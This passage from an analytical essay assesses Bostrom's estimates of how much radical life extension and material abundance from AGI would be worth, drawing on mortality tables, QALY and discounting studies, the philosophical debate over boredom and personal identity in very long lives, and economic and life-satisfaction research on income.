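Recent progress is nowhere near that, although one US figure makes it look close. 401(k) Specialist's *Record U.S. Life Expectancy Raises Bar for Retirement Readiness* reports that US life expectancy rose by 0.6 years in 2024 to a record 79.0. But the older US table used above already had 78.8, so most of the rise reversed an earlier fall. These figures also measure life expectancy at birth, which can rise because fewer young people die, without any gain for a person of 70.

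The chance of living to benefit depends on a person's age and on how long the treatments take to arrive. If death rates stay as they are in the tables and double with every eight years of age, a 50-year-old has about a 90% chance of surviving a ten-year wait, 71% for 20 years and 40% for 30. An 84-year-old has a 29% chance of surviving ten years and less than 2% of surviving 20. Most people now in their twenties could wait 30 years, since about nine in ten of the one-year-olds in *The Life Table* reach 50 (own arithmetic).

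Bostrom's timing models overstate how many people would die during a wait for AGI. They convert an average of 40 remaining years of life into a constant hazard of 1/40, or 2.5% a year. Among eight billion people, that would mean about 200 million deaths a year, roughly three times the actual number. The 40-year average is reasonable, but a constant hazard puts too many of the deaths in the near future, when most people now alive will still be far from old. Over a ten-year wait, 22% of people now alive would die in his model, against about 8% at the present rate (own arithmetic). This affects how much risk of catastrophe would be worth accepting to avoid a delay.

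### Counting every year equally

The simplest way to value the gain is to count every year equally, as ordinary QALY calculations do. 1,400 years are then worth 35 times as much as 40. The moral argument for this is that if a year at age 900 is as good as a year at 30, the person living it is just as real and benefits just as much. Whether a year at 900 would be as good is a separate question.

Comparisons between people should use the number of years gained, because the multiple of 35 is an average and can mislead. A boy of 13 in the Illinois table has 63 years left, so 1,400 years is 22 times as long. For the 84-year-old, it is 200 times as long. But the two would gain almost the same amount, 1,337 and 1,393 years respectively (own arithmetic).

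The main evidence against counting all years of life equally is that people turn down gambles that this approach recommends. Bostrom points out that few would accept a coin flip that doubles their remaining life on heads and kills them on tails, even with a bonus year added. If all years counted equally, the bonus would make it a good bet. Bleichrodt and Pinto's *The Validity of QALYs under Non-Expected Utility* cites a study of men with testicular cancer in which the median patient was indifferent between four healthy years for certain and an even chance of ten years or death, a gamble that would be worth five years if all years counted equally.

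But people may dislike such gambles for reasons unrelated to how they value later years. Bleichrodt and Pinto show that the patients' answer is exactly what we would expect if they valued every year equally but treated the even chance as a 40% chance. People often misjudge or distort probabilities, so a study has to rule this out before it can show that later years are worth less.

### The curvature of 0.26

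*Utility curvature* (γ) measures how quickly extra life loses value as a person has more of it. In Bostrom's main formula, the value of a life of x years is proportional to x^(1−γ), so every year counts equally when γ is 0. His central figure is 0.26, which makes 1,400 years worth about 14 times as much as 40 (35^0.74). Someone with this curvature would take the coin flip only if heads brought at least 102 years, compared with 80 when γ is 0 (own arithmetic).

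Bostrom derives γ from published estimates of the exponent, which he puts at 0.65 to 0.85. His central exponent of 0.74 matches the average that Bleichrodt and Pinto report for years in good health, and probably comes from their paper, which he cites. That average is based on the answers of 49 economics students in Barcelona.

The experiment was designed to keep distorted probabilities from affecting the result. Students imagined having one of two equally likely diseases, with treatment starting before anyone knew which. One treatment gave 55 years if it was disease A and none if it was disease B. The other gave 45 years for A and some number of years for B, and each student chose the number that made the two treatments equally attractive. The median answer was 2.3 years, so living 2.3 years instead of dying immediately was worth as much to them as living 55 years instead of 45. The researchers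 then replaced the zero with 2.3 years and asked again, for six rounds in all. Each round added the same value, but the steps grew longer, reaching 5.3 years in the last round, so later years were evidently worth less to the students.

After six rounds, the median student reached 22.6 years. The experiment therefore measured how value changes over about the first 23 years of further life, and the 14-fold multiple comes from extrapolating that curve to 1,400 years. The students imagined these years under present conditions, and some may have pictured a frail and lonely old age. The researchers think this is unlikely to explain the result.

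Other studies give different exponents. Abellán Perpiñán, Pinto Prades and colleagues, in *A Test of the Predictive Validity of Non-linear QALY Models*, surveyed about 1,300 people in Spain and used ratings from one group to predict the choices of another. Their best exponent was 0.65, which would reduce the multiple from 14 to about 10. This is a better sample than 49 students, but most of the ratings were for lives of ten years. *Quality-Adjusted Life-Years without Constant Proportionality* reports an overall exponent of 0.415, which would reduce the multiple to about 4. That result depends partly on the wording of the questions, since the exponent was 0.40 when they gave lifespans in days and 0.65 when they gave them in years.

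### Discounting later years

A discount rate reduces the value of each year according to how far off it is. At 3%, a year a century from now counts about 5% as much as this year. The expected number of discounted years is 1/(m + 0.03), where m is the annual mortality rate. This is 32.6 for a life expectancy of 1,400 years and 18.2 for one of 40 years, so the longer life is worth only 1.8 times as much. The multiple would be about 2.5 at a rate of 1.5%, and 1.5 at a rate of 5% (own arithmetic).

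Part of this small gain comes from Bostrom's constant hazard, which lowers the baseline in the denominator by spreading the 40 years over some very short lives and some long ones. For a person certain to live exactly 40 more years, the baseline would be 23.3 discounted years and the multiple only 1.4 (own arithmetic).

The case for discounting is that people care less about the distant future and that health economists routinely discount QALYs. Bostrom uses the discount rate only to represent this impatience. Raising it to account for the chance of dying first would count that risk twice, because the mortality hazard already includes it.

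A 3% discount rate is hard to defend as a way of judging how good a life is. It implies that someone would be better off with one more good year now than with 19 good years a century later. People might well choose that way, so discounting may help to predict whether they would vote for a risky project. But it is little help in judging how well their lives would go, because a distant year is no less enjoyable when it arrives.

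Bostrom applies curvature to years that he has already discounted, which reduces the multiple to about 1.5 (own arithmetic). This may count the same preference twice. Abellán Perpiñán and colleagues note that curvature estimated from people's choices mixes impatience with a declining value of extra years, which are difficult to separate. In Bleichrodt and Pinto's data, a curve with a constant discount rate fitted as well as the power curve behind the 0.74. The implied rate is roughly 4.6% a year, which would make 1,400 years worth about 1.5 times as much as 40 (own arithmetic). The same small set of answers therefore supports a multiple of either 14 or 1.5, depending on which curve is extended. The Spanish survey favours the power curve, which predicted choices without a significant error for 32 of 41 health conditions, compared with ten for discounting and seven for counting all years equally.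 But the options in that survey differed only in the first year, so it is weak evidence about centuries.

The best starting point for judging how good the outcome would be for the people in it is 35, and 14 is a cautious alternative. The estimate should also include 1.8, labelled as the value to someone who is impatient today.

### When estimates assume far longer lives

Some estimates go well beyond 1,400 years. Bostrom mentions mind uploading, which would run a person's mind on a computer with regular backups, so that no single accident could end it. The table shows several life expectancies as multiples of 40 years (own arithmetic). The last row is deliberately extreme.

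| Life expectancy | Counted equally | Curvature of 0.26 | Discounted at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 1,400 years | 35 | 14 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 years | 250 | 59 | 1.8 |
| 100 trillion years | 2.5 trillion | 1.5 billion | 1.8 |

With discounting, even an endless life is worth only 33.3 discounted years, and a life of 1,400 years captures almost all of that value. If every year counts equally, the value has no limit, and the longest life anyone can imagine dominates the calculation. A one-in-a-billion chance of living 100 trillion years adds 100,000 expected years, about 70 times as much as a certain life of 1,400 years. No improvement in income, freedom or health during those 1,400 years could match that gain, and nobody has evidence to distinguish a one-in-a-billion chance from a one-in-a-trillion chance. A curvature of 0.26 slows the growth in value as lifespan increases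 but does not stop it.

Less exotic uncertainty causes the same problem. Suppose an analyst assigns a 90% chance to a lifespan of 1,400 years and a 10% chance to one of 140,000 years. The average is 15,260 years, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the unlikely scenario (own arithmetic). If any scenario allows an infinite life, the average is infinite too. Bostrom acknowledges that expected lifespan might be infinite both with and without AGI if stranger possibilities are included, which would make the ratio between the two meaningless, but he sets those possibilities aside.

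It is safest to fix the length of life before valuing it. A hazard of 0.07% is a useful assumption because millions of young adults already live with it. A life expectancy of 10,000 years would require everyone to be permanently about as safe as a ten-year-old is now, with war and engineered pandemics counted as well as traffic. That assumption belongs in a separate scenario with its own probability, not in the average.

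## Whether a very long life would stay worth living

Counting 1,400 years as 35 times as good as 40 assumes that a year at age 900 would be as good as a year at 30. The philosopher Bernard Williams disputed this in *The Makropulos Case* (1973), arguing that any human life would eventually become unbearable, however healthy the person stayed. Most later work on the subject either answers or defends his argument.

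### Boredom or becoming someone else

The title comes from a play by Karel Čapek about a woman, Elina Makropulos, who drinks an elixir that stops her ageing for 300 years. By then nothing interests her any more, so she refuses a second dose and dies. Williams thought the same would happen to anyone, because of what gives people a reason to live.

Some desires take it for granted that a person will be alive. Someone who wants to eat when she is hungry does not stay alive in order to eat. Williams called these *conditional desires*, as Pereira and Timmerman (2020), in *The (un)desirability of immortality*, explain. *Categorical desires* are the ones that make her want to be alive at all, such as the wish to watch her children grow up or to finish a novel. In Pereira and Timmerman's reconstruction, the argument runs roughly like this:

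1. Given enough time, a person either satisfies each of her categorical desires or loses interest in it.
2. At some point, therefore, none of the desires that now keep her going will remain.
3. From then on, either she has nothing to live for and is intolerably bored, or she has developed quite different desires.
4. If she is intolerably bored, she has no reason to go on.
5. If her desires are entirely new, the person who lives on is either not her or so unlike her that she has no reason now to want that future.
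6. Either way, she has no reason now to want to live beyond that point.

Gorman, in *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited*, reads Williams as describing a permanent boredom that comes from having no projects left, so pointing out that ordinary lives contain passing boredom does not answer his argument. On this reading, the argument also assumes that a person can want only a finite number of things, and that each of them runs out in a finite time. Williams gives no estimate of how long that would take, apart from Elina's fictional 300 years.

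### Whether projects and pleasures run out

The philosopher John Martin Fischer answered Williams in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994). He distinguishes self-exhausting pleasures, which people want once or a few times, from repeatable ones. Climbing Everest may be self-exhausting, but people go on enjoying music, food and company if they leave enough time between repetitions. According to the website Against Professional Philosophy (2020), Fischer objects that Williams seems to assume every pleasure eventually exhausts itself, which there is no good reason to believe.

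Spacing out a pleasure can limit how often it is repeated, even over a very long life. A song played once a month gets 300 plays in 25 years, but if played once every five years it would get only 280 in 1,400 years (own arithmetic). Fischer returns to the point in *Life Is Good*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, where he borrows Kierkegaard's comparison with a farmer who rotates crops. He imagines studying physics for a while, then turning to friends, walks, the piano or a novel, and coming back to physics refreshed and with new discoveries to read about.

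Some projects may never end. Pereira and Timmerman collect several examples, including the pursuit of justice, reading every novel while other people keep writing them, and becoming the best musician in the world, which could go on forever if the musician kept inventing instruments.

Shelly Kagan, another American philosopher, thinks that even endless projects would lose their appeal. He suggests that after someone has seen billions of great works of art, an unfamiliar painting would no longer be new in a way that matters. Pereira and Timmerman ask what could determine how fast such interest declines, and doubt that it declines for everything. It would be strange to say that after a certain number of close friendships, another one adds nothing to a person's life. Kagan's suggestion is still plausible for many pleasures, but nobody has evidence about how much interest would remain after several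 centuries.

Forgetting might make a very long life less boring. Christopher Belshaw points out that seeing *Hamlet* for the twentieth time is boring partly because one remembers the other nineteen. Roy Perrett replies that a life of unknowingly repeating things would be "nauseating", since the person would either never reach her goals or have reached them countless times already. Forgetting would also weaken her connection with her earlier self, which is the other half of Williams's dilemma. A treatment that improved memory would protect her identity but make repetition more tedious.

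### What changes if people can leave

Fischer and his co-author Benjamin Mitchell-Yellin distinguish *true immortality*, in which nothing could kill a person, from *medical immortality*, which is the same as an indefinite lifespan. New Statesman's *Is the quest for immortality worse than death* (2019) shows why the difference matters with the example of an elixir that nobody can reverse and that makes suicide impossible. Elina, by contrast, could die if she stopped taking her elixir.

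Williams's argument is much weaker against an indefinite but finite lifespan than against immortality. If every project runs out in some finite time, an endless life would outlast them all, but a 1,400-year life might not. Some of Aaron Smuts's objections also depend on infinite time. He argues that immortals could take no pride in their achievements, because anyone with endless time could produce Shakespeare's plays through persistence alone. This objection doesn't apply to a 1,400-year life, which is too short for random typing to produce even one sonnet.

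His worry about motivation does apply to an indefinite lifespan, because people with centuries ahead of them might put everything off. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin reply that medically immortal people could still die before they finish. They could, but at a yearly risk of 0.07%, delaying a project for ten years adds only a 0.7% chance of dying first (own arithmetic). There are better reasons to expect people not to put everything off. Most people prefer good things sooner, as Pereira and Timmerman note, and children grow up at the same speed however long their parents live.

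David Beglin raises another problem that could arise even in a finite life. He worries that a person with a vast number of projects would care less about each of them. Many people's commitments do seem to matter to them partly because they can have only a few. But a person who lived 1,400 years could still have one marriage or one vocation at a time, so it is unclear how much less she would care about each.

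The option to end one's life weakens arguments from risk the most. Gorman holds that their psychology might let some people enjoy an immortal life, but that nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. Beglin also thinks that people know too little to choose immortality. Their caution makes sense if someone who chooses wrongly would be bored forever. But someone with an indefinite lifespan can find out as she goes whether she enjoys it, and end it if she doesn't.

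She might not want to stop even then. Fischer says that he would choose to go on living after his last project had ended. He compares such a life to a long flight with only crosswords and a few bad articles to pass the time, where the passenger is bored but would not prefer the plane to explode. The comparison covers only milder boredom, since Fischer accepts that boredom can become so extreme that life is no longer worth choosing.

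The table quantifies these possibilities, using a neutral level of 2. In it, a person with a life expectancy of 1,400 years has a life satisfaction of 7 until the boredom Williams described sets in after 300 years. Some people die earlier, so people live an average of 270 years before that point. For comparison, 40 years at a satisfaction of 7 are worth 200 WELLBYs (own arithmetic).

| What happens after 300 years | WELLBYs per person |
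|---|---|
| Satisfaction stays at 7 | 7,000 |
| Satisfaction falls to 3 | 2,480 |
| Satisfaction falls to 1 and the person chooses to die | 1,350 |
| Satisfaction falls to 1 and the person lives on | 220 |

Even if Williams is right about boredom, the long life is nearly seven times as good as the short one for people who choose to die when it is no longer worth living. Almost all of that gain disappears for people who live past that point, as some might because of laws, religious beliefs, family pressure or fear of death. Choosing to die too early would also be a worse mistake than it is now, because a person who did so during a bad decade might lose a thousand good years.

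### Whether it would still be the same person

The identity half of the dilemma can also arise in a finite life, since people can change a great deal in a few decades. Pereira and Timmerman think it is more plausible if becoming "a different person" is meant figuratively. Elina at 900 might literally be the same person as Elina at 30, but so different that the younger woman has no stake in the older one's future.

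Pereira and Timmerman illustrate this with a case by the philosopher Jeff McMahan. A 20-year-old will die within five years unless she takes a treatment that would give her about 60 more years, which she can expect to be happy. The treatment would also transform her personality. She would lose touch with her closest friends and pursue plans that now seem bizarre to her. Pereira and Timmerman expect most people to hesitate or refuse, but Ben Bradley has argued that this reaction is a mistake.

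The treatment changes her suddenly, whereas a long life would change her gradually. Sophie-Grace Chappell compares a person's successive projects to the overlapping threads in a rope. Marya Schechtman answers that people can also lose their identity slowly, and someone might dread becoming a political extremist however long it took.

David Benatar makes an objection that is harder to answer. Small children have few of the desires they will have as adults, and some would find their adult lives baffling. Yet they clearly have a reason to grow up. If a child has a stake in the life of the adult they will become, an almost complete change of desires can't be enough to remove a person's stake in their future.

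The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that personal identity is a matter of degree. *Is death bad?* explains that, on his view, a young adult is the same person as her 40-year-old self to some extent, and as her 80-year-old self to a lesser extent. If what matters in survival is memory and continuity of character, the years in distant centuries belong less to the person who exists today, who might therefore have less of a stake in them.

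Suppose that her concern for her own future halves every 100 years, so that a year three centuries from now counts an eighth as much as this year. This works like a discount rate k of 0.69% a year (ln 2 / 100). With a mortality hazard m of 1/1,400 a year, the expected total is 1/(m + k) = 1/(0.00071 + 0.00693), so 1,400 expected years count as about 131. Even a life with no risk of death would count as only 144 years (own arithmetic).

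The result depends heavily on how fast concern declines. The last column of the table, which I calculated myself, compares the long life with exactly 40 more years, discounted in the same way.

| Concern halves every | 1,400 expected years count as | 40 years count as | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 69 | 31 | 2.2 |
| 100 years | 131 | 35 | 3.7 |
| 500 years | 476 | 39 | 12 |
| Never | 1,400 | 40 | 35 |

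Tausen, Csordas and Macrae (2020), in *The Mental Landscape of Imagining Life Beyond the Current Life Span*, provide some evidence on how connected people feel to a very distant self. They asked 271 online participants, with an average age of 36, to spend 30 seconds imagining a Monday morning at work. One group imagined it at their present age, another at age 201 and a third at age 501. The researchers told the last two groups to assume perfect health. Participants then rated how much the imagined person felt like themselves on a 100-point scale. The averages were 82 for the present, 67 for age 201 and 70 for age 501, with no significant difference between the last two.

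If felt continuity halved every 100 years, the ratings would have been about 26 at age 201 and 3 at age 501 (own arithmetic). Participants instead seem to have felt one modest drop between their real life and any hypothetical one. But imagining a workday for 30 seconds can't convey centuries of changes in memory and character, and participants probably pictured their present selves living at a later date. The study is therefore some evidence against felt continuity halving that quickly, but very weak evidence about how much of a person would really remain.

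The figure of 131 years, like the 3% discount rate, measures what the future is worth to someone choosing now, so it helps little in judging how good the outcome would be. A loss of identity matters more on a strict person-affecting view. If the woman aged 900 is a different person, she exists only because of the transition, so that view might not count her.

Gradual change also doesn't make death less bad when it comes. *Is death bad?* suggests that if people slowly cease to be themselves, they may have reason to worry about ageing as well as death. If a person's concern for her future halved with each century ahead, she would have about 131 weighted years ahead of her at age 900, the same as at 30, and so just as much reason to go on (own arithmetic).

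This helps to explain a disagreement between Williams and the philosopher Thomas Nagel, whom Fischer cites. Nagel imagines choosing each week between one more week of life and a painless death. He would choose the week, and Fischer says that he would do so every time, which he regards as equivalent to choosing to live for ever. The two aren't quite equivalent, because next week's self is always close. A person could want each week as it came and still care little today about a week 900 years away.

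### The full cup and the fair innings

Another reason to doubt the value of extra centuries is that a normal lifespan might be enough. On this view, which Bostrom calls the "full cup" stance, it is bad to die before about seventy, but living much longer makes a person little better off.

On the strictest version, years after seventy add nothing, so 1,400 more years would be worth no more to a 30-year-old than the 40 they would otherwise live. If each year after seventy counted a tenth as much as an earlier one, the 1,400 years would be worth 176 earlier years, or 4.4 times as much as the 40 (own arithmetic, treating both lifespans as certain). Improvements in quality of life before seventy would still count in full.

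The *fair innings* view, which the philosopher John Harris and the health economist Alan Williams have discussed, sounds similar but is usually about fairness between people. On this view, someone who would die before reaching a normal lifespan would get less than her share of life, so she has a stronger claim to treatment than someone who has already reached it. Bostrom points out that if people normally lived to 500, a fair innings would presumably be longer too, whereas the full cup would stay at about seventy. In the imagined society where one person in ten cannot get the treatment, a woman who dies at 85 has had a full cup but not a fair innings, because almost everyone around her will live for centuries.

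Bostrom rejects the full cup because he thinks it confuses age with decay. Old age now often brings several illnesses at once, loneliness, pain and the loss of independence, so extra years may understandably have limited appeal. That is little evidence of how appealing they would be with a young body, among friends who also expect to live long. This is a good argument against a limit at seventy, because the case for that limit rests mostly on poor health. It does not address boredom or changes of character, which could affect people in perfect health.

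### What old people and survey respondents say

Even in present conditions, many old people place a high value on staying alive. In *Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older*, Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues (1998) asked patients at several hospitals how much of a remaining year they would give up in exchange for excellent health. According to Bostrom, more than two-thirds would give up a month at most. In QALY terms, those patients rated their current health at 11/12 (about 0.92, own arithmetic) or higher, although they were ill enough to be in hospital. The people who would make decisions on the patients' behalf systematically underestimated how reluctant the patients were to give up time. A year later, the surviving patients were willing to give up even less.

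Patients who refused to trade length of life for better health were also more likely to want resuscitation and other life-prolonging care, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Long Life Rates Over Health, Aged Say*. Tsevat's explanation was that people adapt to illnesses and disabilities they once thought they could not endure. If so, there is some reason to doubt younger people's predictions that they would hate being 90 or 900.

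Other studies found old people more willing to trade years of life for better health. Ayalon and King-Kallimanis (2010), in *Trading years for perfect health*, report that older Americans in a national sample on average regarded 6.86 years in perfect health as equal to ten in imperfect health. The two studies may differ less than they appear to, because an average of 0.69 is possible even if most people would give up almost nothing. If two-thirds of people were at 0.92 and a third at zero, the average would be 0.61 (own arithmetic). Sherbourne, Keeler and colleagues (1999), in *Relationship between age and patients' current health state preferences*, found that, among 17,707 outpatients, older patients valued their current health less than younger ones did.

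These results are compatible with Bostrom's reply, since people who give up years for better health are objecting to illness, and Ayalon and King-Kallimanis found that people in worse health were more willing to make that trade. But a patient's choice to keep most of her remaining year does not show that she would want to live another thousand years.

People asked directly how long they want to live often give modest answers. *How Long Would You Like to Live?* cites a 2018 survey of 1,500 people in Japan who wanted to live to 77.1 on average, although life expectancy was 81.1 years for men and 87.3 for women. Wanting a shorter life was associated with anxiety about old age, illness, isolation and lack of money. *To Live or Die* cites a study in which only 25.8% of 715 university students in Austria, Norway, Poland and Russia wanted to reach 100, and 21.2% wanted to die before 80.

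More people want a very long life if they are guaranteed lasting health. *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public* (Donner, Fortney and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 1,000 people on whether they would like to live to 85, to 120, to 150 or indefinitely. When guaranteed a youthful mind and body, 797 chose 120 or longer, and 53.1% of those (42% of the whole sample) wanted an unlimited life. When guaranteed only one of the two, 65.3% chose 85.

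In a second survey of 1,500 people by Donner and colleagues, 74.4% wanted to live to 120 or longer with guaranteed health, compared with 57.4% without it. This effect is much smaller than in the first survey, which may have exaggerated it because the same people answered for all three scenarios and could see what had changed. The first survey also offered no age between 85 and 120, so anyone who wanted to reach 100 had to choose a much shorter or longer life.

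Some people also object to life extension for reasons largely unrelated to their own lives. Donner and colleagues cite a 2013 Pew survey in which 56% of Americans said they would refuse treatments to slow ageing and 51% thought such treatments would be bad for society, perhaps because they feared fewer births or entrenched power. Even with guaranteed health, about a fifth of people in Donner and colleagues' first survey and a quarter in their second did not want to reach 120. Optional treatments would suit these people better than a long life that everyone had to accept.

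## Calculating the value of material abundance

The multiples of 35 and 14 for a life of 1,400 years were calculated for people who go on consuming what they consume now. If AGI also made everyone a hundred times richer, each of those years would presumably be better. Economists' standard method puts the improvement at between 8% and 77%, depending mostly on one number that economists have not settled. The same method can give absurd results for poor people, who have the most to gain.

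### What people accept for a risk of death

We need a value for an ordinary year of life before we can say how much better a rich year is. Economists infer it from the money people accept for small risks of death, such as the extra pay in dangerous jobs. If 10,000 workers each accept $1,000 for an extra one-in-10,000 chance of dying, they receive $10 million in total for one expected death. Economists call that sum the *value of a statistical life*.

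Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, takes $10 million as the typical value of life for an American aged 40 with 40 years left, or $250,000 for each remaining year. Americans consume about $40,000 each a year, so a year of life is worth about six years' consumption (6.25 before rounding).

This figure is rough. Jones divides by 40 without discounting. Discounting the 40 years at 3% would reduce them to 23.3 and make a year of life worth nearly 11 years' consumption (own arithmetic). A lower value of life would reduce the figure, and Hall and Jones, in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007), cite estimates that start at only $2 million.

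### A hundred times the consumption

The other input is γ, which here measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as consumption rises. It is separate from the 0.26 that Bostrom uses for extra years. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to the value of a year. When γ is 2, every doubling adds half as much as the one before.

In Jones's formula, the value of a year at consumption c is ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + ln c when γ is 1. The constant ū makes a year at today's average come out at 6. If we count today's average consumption as 1, the formulas are:

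- 6 + ln c, for γ = 1
- 7 − 1/c, for γ = 2

At 100 times today's consumption, the first formula gives 10.6, which is 77% more than 6. The second gives 6.99, which is 16.5% more. The table shows how much better a year becomes at other consumption levels (own calculations).

| Consumption | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 12% | 8.3% | 6.3% |
| 10 times | 38% | 15% | 8.3% |
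| 100 times | 77% | 16.5% | 8.3% |
| Infinite | no limit | 16.7% | 8.3% |

When γ is 2, the first doubling of consumption provides half of all the welfare that more wealth could ever add. At 2% annual growth, that doubling would happen within about 35 years without AGI, so the gains from AGI look smaller against that baseline. If people had 100 times today's consumption 40 years from now, a year of life then would be 56% better than without AGI when γ is 1, and only 7% better when γ is 2 (own arithmetic).

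Wealth improves life proportionally more if a year of life is assumed to be worth less. If a year of life were worth three years' consumption, a hundredfold increase in consumption would make that year 153% better with γ at 1 and 33% better with γ at 2. If it were worth 11 years' consumption, the gains would be 42% and 9% (own arithmetic).

Hall and Jones consider a γ above 1 likely, and Jones notes that much of macroeconomics assumes it. He also dislikes the implication that, with a γ of 1 or below, infinite consumption would justify almost any risk of extinction. That implication is a reason to distrust the formula at extreme wealth, but it is weak evidence about whether γ is closer to 1 or 2 at current incomes.

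### Where the formula fails for the poor

Someone who consumes a tenth of the American average lives on about $4,000 a year. With γ at 2, the formula values a year of her life at 7 − 10 = −3, which implies that she would be better off not being alive. It puts the neutral level at a seventh of the average, or about $5,700 a year. With γ at 3, the neutral level would be about $11,100, which is more than India's average income of $10,332 (own arithmetic). Yet hundreds of millions of people live on less than these amounts and go to great lengths to stay alive.

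The γ = 2 formula goes wrong even above the neutral level. Below about $11,400 a year, it makes a year of life worth less than that year's consumption (own arithmetic). This can't be right, because a person has to be alive to consume anything. Hall and Jones credit the economist Sherwin Rosen with pointing out that people in that range would do better on average by accepting a higher risk of death in exchange for more consumption if they survived.

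The formula fails because its constant comes from how much money Americans with ordinary incomes accept in exchange for taking risks. Those choices don't show how good life is on $4,000 a year, so the steep fall at the bottom of the curve is extrapolated. The logarithmic formula does much better at low incomes. It values the same woman's year at 3.7 and reaches zero only at an income of about $100 a year (own arithmetic).

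One workable fix is to use the logarithm below today's American average and γ = 2 above it. The two curves have the same height and slope at that point, so they join smoothly (own arithmetic). This avoids implying that the world's poor have lives worse than death, but it works only as well as the logarithm fits at low incomes.

### Why the poor gain most

An extra $4,000 a year doubles the consumption of someone who spends $4,000, but adds only a tenth to that of someone who spends $40,000. With logarithmic utility, the first person gains seven times as much utility as the second, and 70 times as much as someone who spends $400,000 (own arithmetic).

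Suppose AGI brought everyone to 100 times today's American average. With the joined curve, the woman on $4,000 would go from 3.7 to 6.99, which makes her year 89% better. The average American's year would be 16.5% better, and almost nothing would change for people who were already very rich (own arithmetic).

This result depends on how people share the growth. If everyone's consumption rose a hundredfold and γ were 1 throughout, rich and poor would each gain 4.6 units. The poor woman's year would still improve by a larger percentage, because she starts lower (own arithmetic). If the owners of AI kept nearly all the new income, the total gain could be tiny even in a very rich economy. An estimate based on average consumption would miss this, so it is better to calculate each income group's gain and add them up.

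### New goods and the upper limit

The limit of 16.7% assumes that people only get more of the goods that already exist. Nathan Rothschild, one of the richest men of his time, died of an infection in 1836, and no quantity of the goods then on sale could have replaced an antibiotic. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) therefore proposes measuring living standards by the value of a statistical life instead of by GDP, the total output of the economy.

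In the simplest example, an economy produces only food, and the welfare a person can get from food in a day is limited. Then somebody invents the string quartet. The welfare from quartets is also limited, but it raises the highest welfare anyone can reach. Food output grows by 5% a year and quartets by 1%. As people approach the limit for food, they spend more of their money on quartets, and measured GDP growth falls from 5% towards 1%. If nobody had invented the quartet, GDP would eventually have been higher, but everyone would have been worse off.

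Their alternative measures *lifetime utility*, the total welfare a person can expect from the rest of her life. The value of a statistical life equals lifetime utility divided by the benefit of one extra dollar. Nobody can observe that benefit, but interest rates show how fast it changes. If savers can earn 5% and their impatience is 1%, they will shift spending towards the future until an extra dollar loses about 4% of its benefit each year. This gives:

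growth of lifetime utility = growth of the value of a statistical life + impatience − interest rate

In preliminary slides from March 2026, Trammell and Jones put these at 6.0%, 1% and 4.7% a year for the United States from 1940 to 2024. At these rates, lifetime utility grew by 2.3% a year, or roughly sevenfold over the period. The paper's abstract gives a more cautious "more than a factor of five", compared with about a doubling when they apply a fixed formula like the ones above to consumption growth.

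These numbers are fragile, as acknowledged in the paper. If the right interest rate is four percentage points above the rate on US Treasury bills, lifetime utility has fallen by more than half since 1940. The slides also show lifetime utility growing by 1.1% a year in the 1950s and 7.4% a year in the 1960s, and falling by 0.5% a year since 1980. It is hard to believe that American lives improved nearly seven times as fast in the 1960s as in the 1950s, so errors in the early estimates of the value of life are a more likely explanation.

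The argument about new goods is stronger than the measurement. It means that 16.7% limits only what more of today's goods could do for an average American, and that inventions could raise the gain further by an unknown amount. But the fivefold gain in lifetime utility already includes the benefit of living longer, so multiplying it by 35 for a life without ageing would count some of the same years twice.

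### Income and life satisfaction

Surveys offer a separate check, since they don't depend on how people trade money against risk. Stevenson compares average life satisfaction in the Gallup World Poll for 2019 to 2021 with GDP per person in 2020. The correlation between satisfaction and the logarithm of income is about 0.8. Richer households are also more satisfied within each of the 25 largest countries, and a given percentage rise in income goes with a similar rise in satisfaction in all of them. γ = 1 would produce this pattern if a point of satisfaction is worth the same everywhere on the scale.

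Researchers have long disagreed about whether the benefit levels off. Stevenson and Justin Wolfers tested the claim that income stops mattering once a country is rich enough, and found no such point. Much of the disagreement among other studies comes from what their surveys ask. In 2010, Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton analysed more than 450,000 responses from Americans and found that daily mood stopped improving at a household income of about $75,000, but people's ratings of their lives kept rising.

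Matthew Killingsworth then used a phone app to ask some 33,000 employed Americans how they felt at random moments. In his data, published in 2021, mood kept rising with income too. He and Kahneman reanalysed the results in 2023, with Barbara Mellers mediating, and found a plateau only among the unhappiest fifth or so, starting at around $100,000. So for most people there is no good evidence of a ceiling at ordinary incomes. But hardly anyone in these surveys earned close to $4 million a year, the income a hundredfold increase would bring, so extending the straight line to that level is a guess.

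Correlations may also exaggerate money's effect on well-being, because cheerful and healthy people may earn more. Experiments avoid this problem. Marinescu, in *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article*, cites a randomised trial of a guaranteed income as evidence that extra money need not improve well-being in the long run. In that trial, 1,000 Americans on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, while a control group received $50. Stress and mental health improved in the first year, but the effect then faded. By contrast, a study of Swedish lottery players found that winners of large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives more than a decade later, though their day-to-day happiness changed much less. The results may differ partly because the trial's payments were temporary, unlike a lottery prize.

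National income can also rise without making people happier. The share of Americans who call themselves "not too happy" has grown since the early 1990s, while incomes have risen. Stevenson's explanations include weaker social ties and income gains that went mostly to the richest. She holds that more income helps if nothing else changes, but an AGI transition would change almost everything else too.

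The satisfaction scale gives another estimate of what abundance could add. If the neutral level is 2, each year at 7 is worth 5 points. Raising a person from 7 to 10 would make each year worth 8 points, a 60% gain. If we assume that each doubling of income adds half a point, she would reach 10 at 64 times her present income (own arithmetic). The 60% gain falls between the 16.5% and 77% from the economists' formula, but it depends on the scale ending at 10.

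### Meaning and national income

Gallup asked people in 132 countries whether they felt their lives had "an important purpose or meaning". Stevenson's chapter shows that people in poor countries were more likely to say yes, although they were much less satisfied with their lives. Marinescu found this negative correlation between income and meaning surprising, but warned that it does not show that higher income reduces meaning.

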